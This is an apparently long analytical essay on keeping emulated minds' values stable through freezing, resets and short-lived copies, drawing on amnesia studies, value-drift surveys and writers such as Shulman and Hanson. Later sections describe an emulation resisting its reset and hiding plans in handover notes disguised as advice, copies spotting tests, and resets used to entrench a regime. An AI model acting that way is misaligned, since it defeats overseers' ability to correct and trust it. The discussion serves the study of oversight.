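L.D. repeated the story as well as the average person, but half an hour later he could recall almost none of it. His IQ does not reflect this deficit. An operator who tested a frozen emulation only with puzzles and conversation could therefore wrongly conclude that freezing had not impaired it.

Another test in the same battery asks people to sort cards by colour, shape or number. They have to work out the rule from hearing whether each card was right, and the examiner changes it without warning. Five of the six patients completed all six stages, and S.N., whose stroke also affected his self-control, completed three. So people who cannot form lasting memories can often discover a rule and abandon it within one sitting. A frozen emulation might manage this too, but the patients may have used kinds of plasticity that it would lack.

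None of the six could sustain a full-time job, but Kwan made this a condition of taking part, so it can't show how often amnesia prevents people from working.

### Choosing for a future one cannot picture

K.C. lost every memory of particular events in his life but kept his general knowledge. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing tomorrow, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his mind as "Blank, I guess". In Kwan's first experiment, he was asked to imagine events in his own future and gave so little detail that he scored below the 1st percentile. If people care about the future only because they can picture it, K.C. should have had little reason to wait for anything.

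Psychologists can test this with money. Kwan offered each patient a series of imaginary choices between a smaller sum now and $100 or $2,000 later, at seven delays from one week to ten years. The computer started with an immediate offer of half the later sum and adjusted it after each choice, until it found the immediate sum that the patient treated as equal to the delayed one. Dividing that by the delayed sum gives a value, v, between 0 and 1. If x is the delay as a fraction of ten years, the area under the line joining the points measures patience:

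A = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)(vᵢ + vᵢ₊₁)/2

Someone who never minds waiting scores 1. Suppose someone else treats $2,000 in five years as worth $1,000 now, and $2,000 in ten years as worth $600. With only those two delays, the points are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.3), and the area is 0.375 + 0.2, or about 0.58.

All six patients fell between the 25th and 81st percentiles of healthy people for both sums, and K.C. was close to the average. The patients also responded normally to risk in a similar test. *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) reported a similar result for K.C. According to Kwan, repeated testing did not systematically change how patiently people with or without amnesia chose. K.C. couldn't imagine spending the money but supposed he would "put it in the bank". D.A. estimated inflation and interest rates, which he knew about from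 his former profession. Knowledge of how the world works seems to be enough for this kind of decision.

Thinking about a real upcoming event, such as an anniversary, makes healthy people more willing to wait for money they would receive at the time of that event. Kwan found this effect in some of the patients too. B.L. responded more than most healthy people, while K.C. was at the 5th percentile. How badly a patient imagined the future did not predict the effect. Other researchers got a somewhat different result with a similar task, so this finding is less secure than the one about ordinary patience.

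Patience over imaginary money is only a small part of what a person values. Craver, Rosenbaum and others have also put standard moral dilemmas to people with this kind of amnesia, and their judgements resembled those of healthy people. In *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, Craver, Cova and colleagues examined the common preference for a guaranteed gain over a risky but better one. According to one theory, this preference comes from imagining how much one would regret losing. If so, the patients should have lacked it, but they had it. Existing values can therefore apparently guide choices without new memories. The experimenters didn't try to change anyone's values, so these tests can't show whether those values would survive months of reward for something else.

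The patients do worse when a good choice depends on a long run of results. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay more at first but lose money overall. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour in a person*, cite findings that people with hippocampal damage form no clear preference for the better decks even after many draws. Failing to learn which decks are bad is different from not caring about losses, and the person with amnesia whom they tested was neither reckless nor impulsive. A frozen emulation might likewise keep its original's caution but keep trusting a supplier that had let it down twenty times.

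### Wanting something without remembering why

Some people with amnesia learn to make the right choices without knowing they have learned anything. In 2005 Bayley, Frascino and Squire trained two patients, E.P. and G.P., who had large lesions of the medial temporal lobes and could not form new conscious memories. On each trial the patients saw one of eight pairs of objects and had to choose the correct object, which was always the same for that pair. Both patients learned the pairs gradually over many weeks, although at the start of every session they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects.

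Both patients' learning was rigid. BioEd Online's *Humans learn without explicit thought* reports that they failed when the experimenters stopped presenting the objects in pairs. Squire nevertheless concluded that "our preferences, dispositions, skills" arise from this kind of learning. That goes well beyond the experiment, which showed that people could choose the correct objects but not that they came to want anything new. If reward learning without a working hippocampus is always this rigid, the accountant might develop a pull towards approval in one kind of file and feel nothing in another.

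An earlier experiment connects such learning to the striatum. In 1996 Knowlton, Mangels and Squire compared people who had amnesia with people who had Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons that supply the striatum. Both groups had to predict rain or sunshine from tarot cards. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes a version in which one card goes with rain 75 percent of the time, another goes with sunshine 75 percent of the time, and two others each favour one outcome 57 percent of the time. Players see one to three cards at once and find out after each guess whether they were right. Because no card is fully reliable, remembering a single trial doesn't help much.

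The amnesic patients learned normally for at least the first 50 trials but remembered little about the task, while the Parkinson's patients remembered the task well but learned it badly. The two conditions are therefore rough natural counterparts of freezing the hippocampus and freezing the striatum. Knowlton and her colleagues concluded that the striatum matters for acquiring "nonmotor dispositions and tendencies" as well as movements. *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, a later paper, cites growing doubt about whether the task draws mainly on unconscious learning. The evidence from E.P. and G.P. is less open to this doubt because they had so little conscious memory to draw on.

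Experiments on social preferences come closer to value drift. Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio studied an amnesic man known as Boswell, who over several days met one person who was always pleasant to him, one who was always unpleasant and one who was neutral. He later recognised none of them, but when asked whom he would go to for a favour, he tended to choose the pleasant one. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* describes a much earlier case, in which the psychologist Édouard Claparède pricked an amnesic patient with a pin hidden in his hand as he shook hers. She was afterwards reluctant to shake his hand but did not recall the incident.

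Learning of this kind can also cope with mixed rewards. *Emotion-based learning* describes a profoundly amnesic patient, S.L., who did at least as well as healthy people at the gambling task in three weekly sessions, even though the pattern of rewards changed between sessions. He recalled nothing of the earlier sessions and did not recognise the examiner. Other amnesic patients fail at the task, so S.L. may be unusual.

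Feelings can also outlast the memory of their cause. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, showed sad and happy film clips to five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that within ten minutes the patients had forgotten most or all of what they saw, while healthy viewers remembered six to eight times as many details. One woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips and later could recall nothing about them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour.

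This doesn't necessarily involve learning. Hormones or persistent neural activity could sustain a mood for half an hour, and both would continue in an emulation with all its long-term plasticity turned off. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that preferences change without memory, but better evidence about how people respond to a feeling they can't explain. Another patient said that when she feels really sad, "I have to find out why". Feinstein suggests that sadness lasts longer when people don't know its cause, but he did not test this by telling some patients the cause.

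This is why freezing only the hippocampus would be a poor way to protect an emulation's values, which could still change without the emulation knowing why. After a few months, the accountant might feel uneasy about reporting awkward findings, look for a reason, and settle on a respectable one, such as that the findings are usually trivial. The accountant would sincerely give an interviewer that reason, but it wouldn't be the real cause of the unease.

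### Which jobs need memory

Single judgements depend least on new memories. Deciding whether an expense is deductible, or whether a translated sentence means the same as the original, takes a minute or two and uses old knowledge plus whatever is on the page. Intelligence tests consist largely of items like these, and Kwan's patients did well on them. A frozen emulation should make such judgements nearly as well as its original, provided its knowledge doesn't go out of date. An accountant frozen in 2040 would need to be shown the 2045 tax rules for every question they affect.

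An hour's analysis is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the intermediate results are written down or have to be remembered. If the accountant adds up columns in a spreadsheet, each total stays visible and there is little to remember. But if the important clue is that a name on page 40 also appears on page 3, the original accountant might vaguely recognize the name on reaching page 40. The frozen accountant, like L.D. with the story, may have forgotten page 3 by then and would have to search for every name deliberately. Interruptions would also do more damage than usual, as when H.M. was distracted and lost the number 584. A frozen emulation could probably do an hour's work of the first kind, though more slowly, but would miss things in work of the second kind.

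A frozen emulation mostly could not do a month's research without outside help, because it would have to learn new concepts, remember which approaches failed and develop a sense of which results to trust. A month of 160 working hours contains 320 half-hours, and the emulation would start nearly all of them with only the knowledge it had when frozen and what it could see. Handover notes can preserve conclusions, but they are a poor substitute for familiarity. Someone who has spent three weeks with a data set can often tell at a glance that a number is wrong, but would struggle to write down how.

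The length of a job is only a rough guide to whether a frozen emulation can do it. Translating a long manual could take a month and need almost no new memories, while a ten-minute negotiation could fail if the other side refers to a promise made the day before. A better guide is how much the worker must know at the end that wasn't available at the start, and whether all of it can stay in view.

### Where the comparison breaks down

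Some of the patients' difficulties may come from missing brain tissue rather than missing plasticity. K.C.'s trouble imagining the future is a likely example. A frozen emulation would still have a hippocampus that sends signals, so it might picture next week without difficulty. But imagining a new scene means linking details that have never occurred together. Kwan cites experiments in which people with hippocampal damage failed to keep track of how objects related to one another, even over short delays. If the healthy hippocampus makes such links through rapid changes that a freeze would block, a frozen emulation would share K.C.'s problem.

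In other respects the patients are better off than a frozen emulation, because they can still change. When D.G. woke in hospital after his cardiac arrest, he thought he was 22, half his real age, and did not remember his children. In the following months he came to recognise his family again and relearned or recovered facts such as his address. Some of that may have been healing, but some was probably learning, and a frozen emulation could do neither. It also couldn't acquire the habits patients use to cope, such as reaching for a diary before answering a question. However, *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* reports that temporal lobe damage impairs unconscious learning of some complex sequences, so a patient's failure at a task doesn't prove that the task required conscious memory.

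The patients also rely on other people's memories. An examiner gives the instructions, keeps the session on course and writes down the answers. In the experiment on personal events, Kwan let participants consult calendars and electronic devices, which helped them a great deal. When S.N. could not name anything in his more distant future, his mother suggested several events. A frozen emulation would need the same kind of help from someone. If its employer provided that help, the emulation would have no memories of its own to check the employer's account against.

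## Choosing a saved state and how often to return to it

Resetting is a compromise between freezing an emulation and letting it learn indefinitely. All of the emulation's plasticity stays on during the reset interval, the time it experiences between resets, so it can get to know a client and improve at its job. The reset then erases everything it learned, along with any change in what it wants. How well resetting protects the emulation's values depends on how good the saved state is and how much the emulation can change in one interval.

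### A trusted state and a reset scientist

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes resets as a way to get workers with known loyalties. Every copy of a saved state starts with the same motives, so an employer who tests one state thoroughly learns about all its copies. The employer would put copies through psychological tests and staged situations and monitor their software as they responded. Working copies would gradually diverge from the tested state, so each would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of that state. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

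One of his examples is arms control between two countries that distrust each other. They could send joint teams of monitors into each other's territory, with copies of each side's trusted emulation on every team. Any monitor could raise the alarm, but only in short, public messages that leave little room for coded information. The monitors would also return regularly to their saved states. A monitor who saw the layout of a military base on Monday might know nothing about it on Tuesday, so the reset would protect the inspected country's secrets as well as the monitor's loyalty.

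In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, sketched a more extreme version. An operator would emulate a brilliant and deeply ethical scientist, run the emulation very fast, and give it the task of taking over the world for everyone's good. The emulation would return to its original state every subjective hour. Only handover notes, which an emulation writes for the version that runs after a reset, would survive, in a virtual book or library. An early objection was that an hour leaves little time to read them. A subjective week might be safe enough, since a stable adult's character rarely changes much in a week.

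Shulman relies mainly on testing, while Armstrong relies on having found an exceptionally good person. Armstrong also gives that person far more power, so a mistake about their character would do far more damage.

### Resetting a mind that has become inflexible

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, gives a reason to reset emulations even if their values never change. Hanson argues that brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. An emulation need not age physically, but within a few subjective centuries it would lose out to younger ones and have to retire. Hanson puts peak productivity at a subjective age of 50 or more. If he is right, an employer might want to return an emulation to its most productive age. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, adds that faster emulations would age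 faster mentally. At a thousand times human speed, three subjective centuries would pass in less than four months.

Hanson makes a similar argument about software, which he thinks becomes more rigid the more engineers work on it. Lemire (2015) disagrees in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, arguing that old programs usually fail because people stop updating them while everything around them changes. If Lemire's explanation also applied to minds, resetting would make the problem worse, because a saved state is a mind that nobody has updated.

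The comparison with software is weak. Code becomes rigid partly because programmers can no longer understand it, but a brain can learn without anyone understanding it. Some mental slowing in old age probably comes from failing cells and blood vessels, which programmers needn't emulate. Nobody has observed a healthy brain with 200 years of experience, so the risk of growing rigid with experience is a much more speculative reason to reset than value drift. It also matters little when choosing between daily and monthly resets.

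### Testing candidate states

The operator would have many saved states to choose from. Hanson expects that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or about 24,000 times in a 2,000-hour working year. The operator might test only a handful, perhaps from mornings when the emulation was rested, in a good mood and used to its simulated body.

Testing a saved state is in one way easier than testing a person, because a copy takes the test and the state itself stays the same. Testers can offer one copy a small bribe and another a large one, and neither will know about the other offer. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of one person, drug some of the copies, and keep others in various environments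 for years, while checking their neural activity for signs of lying. The paper also warns that some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds.

Testers also have to stop the emulation from recognising a test. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers at least as capable as the emulation could anticipate the clues it might use. They would still struggle to stage some situations, such as years of slow pressure. Short reset intervals reduce this problem. If the emulated accountant works for only 40 hours between resets, testers can run the full 40 hours hundreds of times with different files and reviewers, which they couldn't do with a 30-year career.

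Hanson expects emulations to suspect they are in a simulation whenever something unusual happens, and so to behave especially loyally. This might make them more reliable in a real crisis, but it makes staged temptations less informative. A copy that refuses an unusually large bribe because it suspects a test might still give in to everyday pressure from a friendly reviewer.

Psychologists' work on values suggests what else to look for in a candidate. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, questioned 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the more important a value was, the more stable it tended to be. A candidate who puts honesty above almost everything else may therefore be a safer choice than one who merely approves of it. Ramos et al. (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*,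 followed 7,126 children and adolescents and reported that values that fit together badly tend to change later. An operator might therefore treat conflicting values in a candidate as a warning, though this evidence comes from young people, whose values are still forming.

The candidate should also know about the resets. If the operator saves the accountant's state before explaining them, every new version will have to hear the same unwelcome news. Saving it after the accountant has had time to think about the news avoids this, but any resentment the accountant feels when the state is saved will return with every reset.

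### How quickly human values change

To decide how often to reset an emulated mind, an operator needs to know roughly how fast values drift. The best available evidence comes from surveys that ask people how important things such as security, achievement or helping others are to them, then ask again years later. Researchers often report rank-order stability, the correlation between the earlier and later scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 means the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones.

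Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times over 12 years. The average correlation was about 0.53 between surveys one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. It would be odd if people changed a great deal in one year and then hardly at all for the next eleven. A more likely explanation is that the questionnaire is imprecise, so people's answers vary even when their values don't. A simple model separates the two effects:

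r(t) = q·sᵗ

Here r(t) is the correlation after t years, q is the reliability of the questionnaire, and s is the fraction of the true correlation that survives each year. The correlations of 0.532 after one year and 0.441 after twelve give a q of about 0.54 and an s of about 0.983, so the true correlation would fall by about 1.7 percent a year. This estimate is rough because it assumes that real change happens at a constant rate.

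*Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* shows a similar effect. The average correlation for personality traits was 0.68 between the first and third years of training, and 0.69 between the third and sixth. If only lasting changes had kept these correlations below 1, and the changes in one period were unrelated to those in the other, the correlation between the first and sixth years should have been about 0.47 (0.68 × 0.69), but it was 0.56.

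The person's age when the state was saved also matters. Jin (2010), in *Stability and change in values*, pooled earlier long-term studies and found that values change most in emerging adulthood, the years around twenty. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, German participants' values correlated at around 0.50 between surveys in their twenties, and mostly at 0.64 to 0.72 by their mid to late forties. However, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis with 189 samples on rank-order stability, found that the stability of personality levels off in young adulthood, with little sign of a rise after age 25. An operator should probably avoid a 19-year-old's saved state, but the case for preferring a 50-year-old's to a 30-year-old's is weaker.

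These slow changes add up over a lifetime. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) followed people for 50 years and found that their personality traits at the start and end had an average correlation of only 0.31, after correcting for measurement error. The average trait also shifted by half a standard deviation, mostly towards greater maturity. According to Simply Psychology's *Development of Narcissism Across the Life Span*, a large review found that narcissism typically declines from age 8 to 77. Much of the change that resetting prevents is therefore maturation. An accountant who is always reset to a state saved at 25 would not develop the emotional steadiness that people tend to gain with age.

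Major events can change values faster than time alone. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies and measured change in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Their overall figure was 0.33, but results varied so much between studies that it means little by itself. Values changed by 0.28 to 0.46 with the passage of time, depending on the type of value, and by no more than that after education or emigration. The largest effects were on the importance of security, tradition and conformity, at 0.94 for war and terrorism and 0.79 for regional economic upheaval, but these figures come from only three and two samples respectively. Opposed values, such as power and concern for others, also all show positive effects, although the usual theory expects one to fall as the other rises. The figures may therefore be a better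 measure of how much values changed than of the direction in which they changed.

### Setting the interval

If an emulation's values drifted at the rate estimated from the Dutch survey, even a yearly reset would keep them very close to the original. If they drifted 100 times as fast, a multiplier chosen arbitrarily for illustration, the interval between resets would matter more.

| Time since the saved state | True correlation at the human rate | At 100 times the human rate |
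|---|---|---|
| One hour | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| One week | Above 0.999 | 0.97 |
| One year | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Even at the faster rate, a weekly reset prevents nearly all the drift, and an hourly reset prevents very little more. Gradual drift alone is therefore a poor reason for Armstrong's one-hour interval.

Some emulations might well drift faster than people do. An isolated one might have no old friends to object if it changed. An emulation with great power would also meet less resistance to its mistakes, and might hear mostly from people who wanted something from it. These surveys provide little evidence about the common belief that power corrupts. Power was the least stable value in the Dutch survey, but the survey measured how much participants wanted power, and few of them can have gained much of it.

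Running an emulation faster doesn't by itself change how much it drifts per subjective hour, but it gives everyone else less time to notice the drift. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes Hanson's prediction that some emulations would live whole lifetimes while slower ones began a single thought. At a thousand times human speed, 12 subjective years pass in under four and a half days. Speed also isolates an emulation. At that speed, if a friend takes ten minutes to answer a message, the emulation waits almost a subjective week for the reply.

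The survey estimates also don't measure the kind of change that most threatens the accountant. Someone can rate honesty just as highly on a questionnaire while learning to leave awkward findings in a footnote. In the earlier example, ten rewards gave a signal most of its value, and the accountant would receive ten approvals by Monday lunchtime. A weekly reset wouldn't prevent the pull toward approval from forming, but it would prevent months of rewards from strengthening it. Even an hourly reset wouldn't stop someone from changing the accountant's mind in a single conversation.

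A practical rule is to make the interval between resets no longer than the longest run the testers have thoroughly checked. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends frequent resets partly because they let testers concentrate on shorter inputs. If nobody has watched a copy work for more than a week, the operator has little direct evidence of what happens in the second week.

### How handover notes fill the interval

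An emulation that is reset often needs handover notes for any long project, but reading them takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour of work adds one minute of reading, and that the emulation is reset every hour and spends the last five minutes writing notes. After 55 hours of work in total, the notes take 55 minutes to read, which leaves no time for work. If the emulation is instead reset every 40 hours and spends the last hour writing, it reaches this limit when the notes take 39 hours (2,340 minutes) to read, after 2,340 hours of work. That is slightly more than a year in a full-time job.

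Progress slows long before that. If L is the limit, the total work done after n intervals is:

Wₙ = L(1 − (59/60)ⁿ)

| Intervals completed | Total work, one-hour interval | Reading at the next start | Total work, 40-hour interval | Reading at the next start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 hours | 9 minutes | 362 hours | 6 hours |
| 50 | 31 hours | 31 minutes | 1,330 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 | 45 hours | 45 minutes | 1,904 hours | 32 hours |
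| 200 | 53 hours | 53 minutes | 2,259 hours | 38 hours |

After a hundred one-hour intervals, the emulation spends 45 minutes of each hour reading and has ten minutes to work. Total work approaches the limit but never reaches it.

Summaries can remove the limit. If the emulation rewrites its notes each time so that they never take more than 20 minutes to read, it can work for 35 minutes of every hour indefinitely. But each rewrite can lose details, and if 98 percent survive each one, only about 36 percent remain after 50 rewrites. The losses are unlikely to be random, because people who summarise tend to keep conclusions and drop doubts and failed attempts. For example, the emulation may keep "the client explained the payment" but drop "she seemed nervous and had no receipt".

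Alternatively, the emulation could keep all its notes and read only the ones it needs. If it reads a tenth of them each time, the limits rise to 550 and 23,400 hours. But it has to know what to look up, and might not realise that a note about another client matters to the file it is working on.

Summaries can also change what the reader decides. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving several fresh copies different summaries of the same situation, with the evidence and arguments in different orders, and letting them compare their conclusions. If the copies disagree, the choice of summary has probably affected the answer. Running several copies would cost too much for every expense claim, but it would be reasonable before accusing a client of fraud.

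### What may pass across a reset

Notes can carry drift across a reset, much as the frozen accountant's notebook could change its conduct. The risk is greater here in one respect, because the emulation writes the notes at the end of the interval, when its values may have moved furthest. An accountant who has come to like easy approvals might sincerely write that certain checks are a waste of time. The next version would trust this advice because it appears to come from itself. It might then drift a little further and write slightly worse advice for its successor.

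The operator could limit what the notes contain, for example to completed forms and tables of figures, which leave less room for persuasion than free text. The messages of Shulman's monitors are short and public for a similar reason. But such limits would also exclude much of what makes notes useful, such as a hunch about which client to watch. No limit can make notes completely safe, because they are only useful if they can influence the next version.

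Another option is to have a fresh copy check the notes before the next version reads them. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends a similar arrangement, in which less-informed versions of a system supervise more experienced ones. The fresh copy would probably strike out advice to skip checks, but it might also strike out a sound discovery that looks wrong to someone who hasn't done the work.

### Replacing an outdated state

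Even a perfectly chosen state becomes outdated. Hanson expects emulations that run at less than about a thousand times human speed to see their jobs change before their careers end. The work a saved state was chosen for would change too, and each year the state's notes would have to cover more new laws, programs and clients. Eventually the operator would do better to start a copy from the old state, teach it what has changed, test it and save it as the new starting point. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests finding the smallest change that gives a trusted system the skill it needs, then testing the result thoroughly.

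Each replacement of the saved state could make some drift permanent. Suppose testers compare each new state only with the one before it, and accept a shift of up to 0.1 standard deviations in any value. Ten replacements could then move a value by a full standard deviation without any new state failing the test. Testers should compare every new state with the original too, and keep the original so they can run it again.

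The original could also judge its proposed successor. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several grounds for suspecting drift. The successor's wishes might contradict something the original had clearly stated, or a fair summary of them might convince the original that the successor had broken a rule the original never wanted broken. The successor's views might also depend on the order in which it heard the arguments. These checks could catch a good deal of drift, but they could also reject an honest change of mind that the original finds appalling.

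### Faults that return and copies that agree

A reset restores the saved state's faults along with its virtues. If confident clients impress the accountant too easily, they will do so after every reset. An ordinary accountant might learn from one humiliating mistake, but the emulation can only read that it once made one. Notes telling it to be careful may not help, since people often give in to weaknesses they know they have.

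Running several copies doesn't solve this. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests taking a majority vote among many systems, but only as a remedy for drift that is effectively random. If 11 copies each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a file, the majority will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. But if the saved state has a blind spot for one kind of fraud, all 11 copies may miss it and agree that the file is fine. An operator who took their agreement as strong evidence would be worse off than one who relied on a single copy and stayed suspicious. A check by someone with a different background would be more useful than adding another copy.

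### An emulation that opposes its next reset

An emulation may agree to resets when the operator saves its state but later change its mind. By the time a reset is due, it might have made a friend or be close to solving a problem it cares about. Hanson, in *How Culturally Plastic?*, quotes the critic Steven Poole, who says he would regard a plan to upload his mind and destroy his body as a threat of murder. An emulation that saw a reset the same way, rightly or not, would have a strong motive to resist. Hanson assumes that emulations' culture would come to support habits that are productive in their world. The reviewer in *Reason* expects serious conflict, but notes that a copy with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a rebellion.

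An emulation that can't prevent its own reset could use the notes to leave its successors part of a plan to prevent a later one, perhaps disguised as ordinary advice. This could happen even if nobody intended it from the beginning. If even one version in a thousand objects strongly enough to leave such a message, an emulation that is reset every hour will probably produce one within a few months. Longer intervals mean fewer versions, but they give each version more time to object and plan. It would be wise to test how copies behave in the last hours before a reset, when promises and threats about their future have little force.

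### Repeated attempts at persuasion

The person who controls the resets can use them against the emulation. An employer could retry failed arguments on the accountant, as with a frozen emulation. Unlike freezing, a reset also restores the accountant's mood and brain chemistry exactly, so the employer can find out which words made the difference. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* points out that backups allow someone to run the same copy of a person repeatedly on different information. This would be useful for both research and manipulation. If each new argument has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 works is about 87 percent.

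The methods for testing a candidate would also help a manipulator. Someone who has held thousands of conversations with copies of the accountant will know what frightens it and whom it trusts. An outside body could protect against this by controlling the saved states and keeping a record of every run. The accountant would remember only the conversation in which it agreed to hide a loss, but an auditor could see from the record that it had refused 62 times before.

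### Hanson's doubts about superorganisms

Shulman expects groups of self-sacrificing copies to be so productive that they might dominate an unregulated economy. Hanson disagreed, arguing in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on brief copies of one central emulation could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapted to different tasks would each learn something useful, but there might be no easy way to merge their minds. An emulation that is best on average might also be much worse at each task than a specialist. If 50 accountants spend a year with 50 different clients, a weekly reset discards 50 kinds of experience, except for what fits in their notes.

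Hanson also suspects that extreme loyalty has drawbacks. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to work well in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility. He thinks emulations could get most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks from property rights, contracts and trade. A copy could agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it, without sharing all its employer's values.

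These objections are stronger against Shulman's forecast than against resetting as a safeguard. A firm that wants honest audits may accept less innovation to get them. Hanson also warns that detecting and removing differences in values could be expensive. Resetting avoids some of that cost, because the firm doesn't have to find out which copies have drifted before replacing them, but it still has to pay for testing the saved state and checking the notes. Hanson has good reason to doubt that loyalty within a group of copies would spread to a whole civilisation. People share values more closely within a team than within a nation, and Shulman does not show that copying would change this on a large scale.

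### Resets that could make a regime permanent

A government could use resets to keep its officials loyal indefinitely. Shulman imagines copies of a few trusted saved states staffing the army, police and civil service, with fresh copies replacing them after short periods of work. There might be enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. He notes that such a force could ban weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal democratic constitution, but it could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

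In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky describes how whoever controls a virtual environment could program it to return itself and everyone in it to an earlier state if a particular thing changed, such as who held power or which religion was dominant. Such a reset could undo a successful rebellion and erase the participants' memory of it. People outside could still hack or destroy the computers, but Karnofsky points out that the computers might one day be light-years away from anyone who wanted to. He finds the idea disturbing, though he adds that the same method could protect human rights permanently.

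*AGI and Lock-in* makes the broadest claim, that with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person), an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. The institution could store the minds that define its goals, wake them to judge new situations, reset its workers often, and avoid philosophical questions that might change the workers' views. The paper argues that this would be possible, not that it is likely, and the longest timescales assume that no rival could overthrow the institution.

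Past regimes have often fallen when their own soldiers or officials stopped believing in them. A policeman may obey for ten years, see too many people beaten, and finally refuse. An emulated policeman who returns to the same saved state every week would never remember more than a week of those beatings. Resets would not make him obey an order that the saved state would refuse, so a regime that depended on them would also need a saved state that was already cruel or credulous enough to obey. It could look for one through thorough testing and, if it found one, keep reusing it.

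## Giving work to short-lived copies

A reset returns the working emulation to an earlier state, so it forgets the job. With short-lived copies, the original emulation carries on with its life and may keep learning while the copies do the work. The copies can also work in parallel, so fifty copies of an accountant could check fifty sets of expenses in the same hour.

The short-lived copies spend the day with the reviewer, and any desire for approval they develop does not outlast them. Only what comes back from the copies affects the continuing emulation. This arrangement protects the emulation's values only if the operator controls what comes back, and it is useful only if the work divides into pieces that someone new to the job can finish quickly.

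### Hanson's spurs

Hanson calls such copies "spurs" in *The Age of Em*. A spur begins at the start of the workday and ends or retires by the end of the day, and many of its tasks take about a subjective hour. He expects spurs to do most of the work in a society of emulations. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he says they would typically last only a few hours.

His reason is that spurs cut costs, by his estimate by a factor of two or three, though the employer loses whatever a continuing worker would have learned from the task. In the economy he forecasts, competition has pushed wages down nearly to the price of the hardware, so a firm that didn't use spurs would probably lose business to one that did. For someone worried about value drift, the lost learning is also an advantage.

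Tiredness explains why a spur might last an hour, but most of the saving probably comes from not paying for sleep and leisure. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes Hanson's figures for mental fatigue: performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent for each minute of rest. A copy that works for an hour without a break therefore ends about 6 percent below its best. Replacing it with a rested copy saves the tenth of the day that a continuing worker would spend on breaks. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day, and someone has to pay for the computing during the other 12. A copy that exists only while it works avoids that expense, which by itself halves the cost.

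Hanson leaves open whether a spur ends or retires. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a very slow retirement is cheap. In Alexander's illustration, a year at normal speed costs $100 and a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, so $10 invested at 1 percent would pay for the retirement indefinitely. The retired copy would experience about a week every twenty years. But an operator who retired 54 copies a week would have 2,808 after a year, which together would cost as much to run as nearly three full-speed workers, and the number would keep growing. Slower retirement would cost less, but a war or bankruptcy would be more likely to end it before the copy had experienced much.

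### Shulman's copies at peak alertness

Shulman describes a similar arrangement, based on the fact that people work much better at some times than at others because fatigue, boredom and recent distractions affect their output. An operator who regularly saves an emulation's state can find the save from when it was working best. Whenever a short task comes up, the operator runs a copy of that save and deletes the copy as soon as the task is done, which frees the computer for the next one.

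Shulman suggests that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, but he does not derive the figure. The figure is plausible for an emulation that keeps ordinary office hours. One that works 40 of the week's 168 hours spends less than a quarter of its computing time on work, so a copy that did nothing else would produce about four times as much in the same computing time. An emulation that already works 12 hours a day would gain that much only if its alertness also varied a great deal.

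Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and carries nothing over from one day to the next. The hospital saves the surgeon's state after one good night's sleep and starts a copy from it. When the copy tires, it finishes its operation, and a rested copy takes over. The copies never need to sleep, but they don't remember yesterday's patients, so follow-up visits would depend entirely on the records.

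Some jobs take longer to prepare for than a peak lasts. For these, Shulman would let the emulation learn what the job requires, save its new state, and start copies from that state. The accountant might spend six hours reading a client's files before the operator saved its state. Every copy would then remember the files, which is much better than reading a summary. The new state would also include any other changes from those six hours, such as a liking for the client's finance director.

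### From the starting state to the result

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a client has paid any supplier twice. The operator first chooses between an older state that testers have examined at length and a recent one that knows the client. The older state is good enough for this mechanical check. The recent one would be better, though riskier, for judging whether the finance director's story makes sense.

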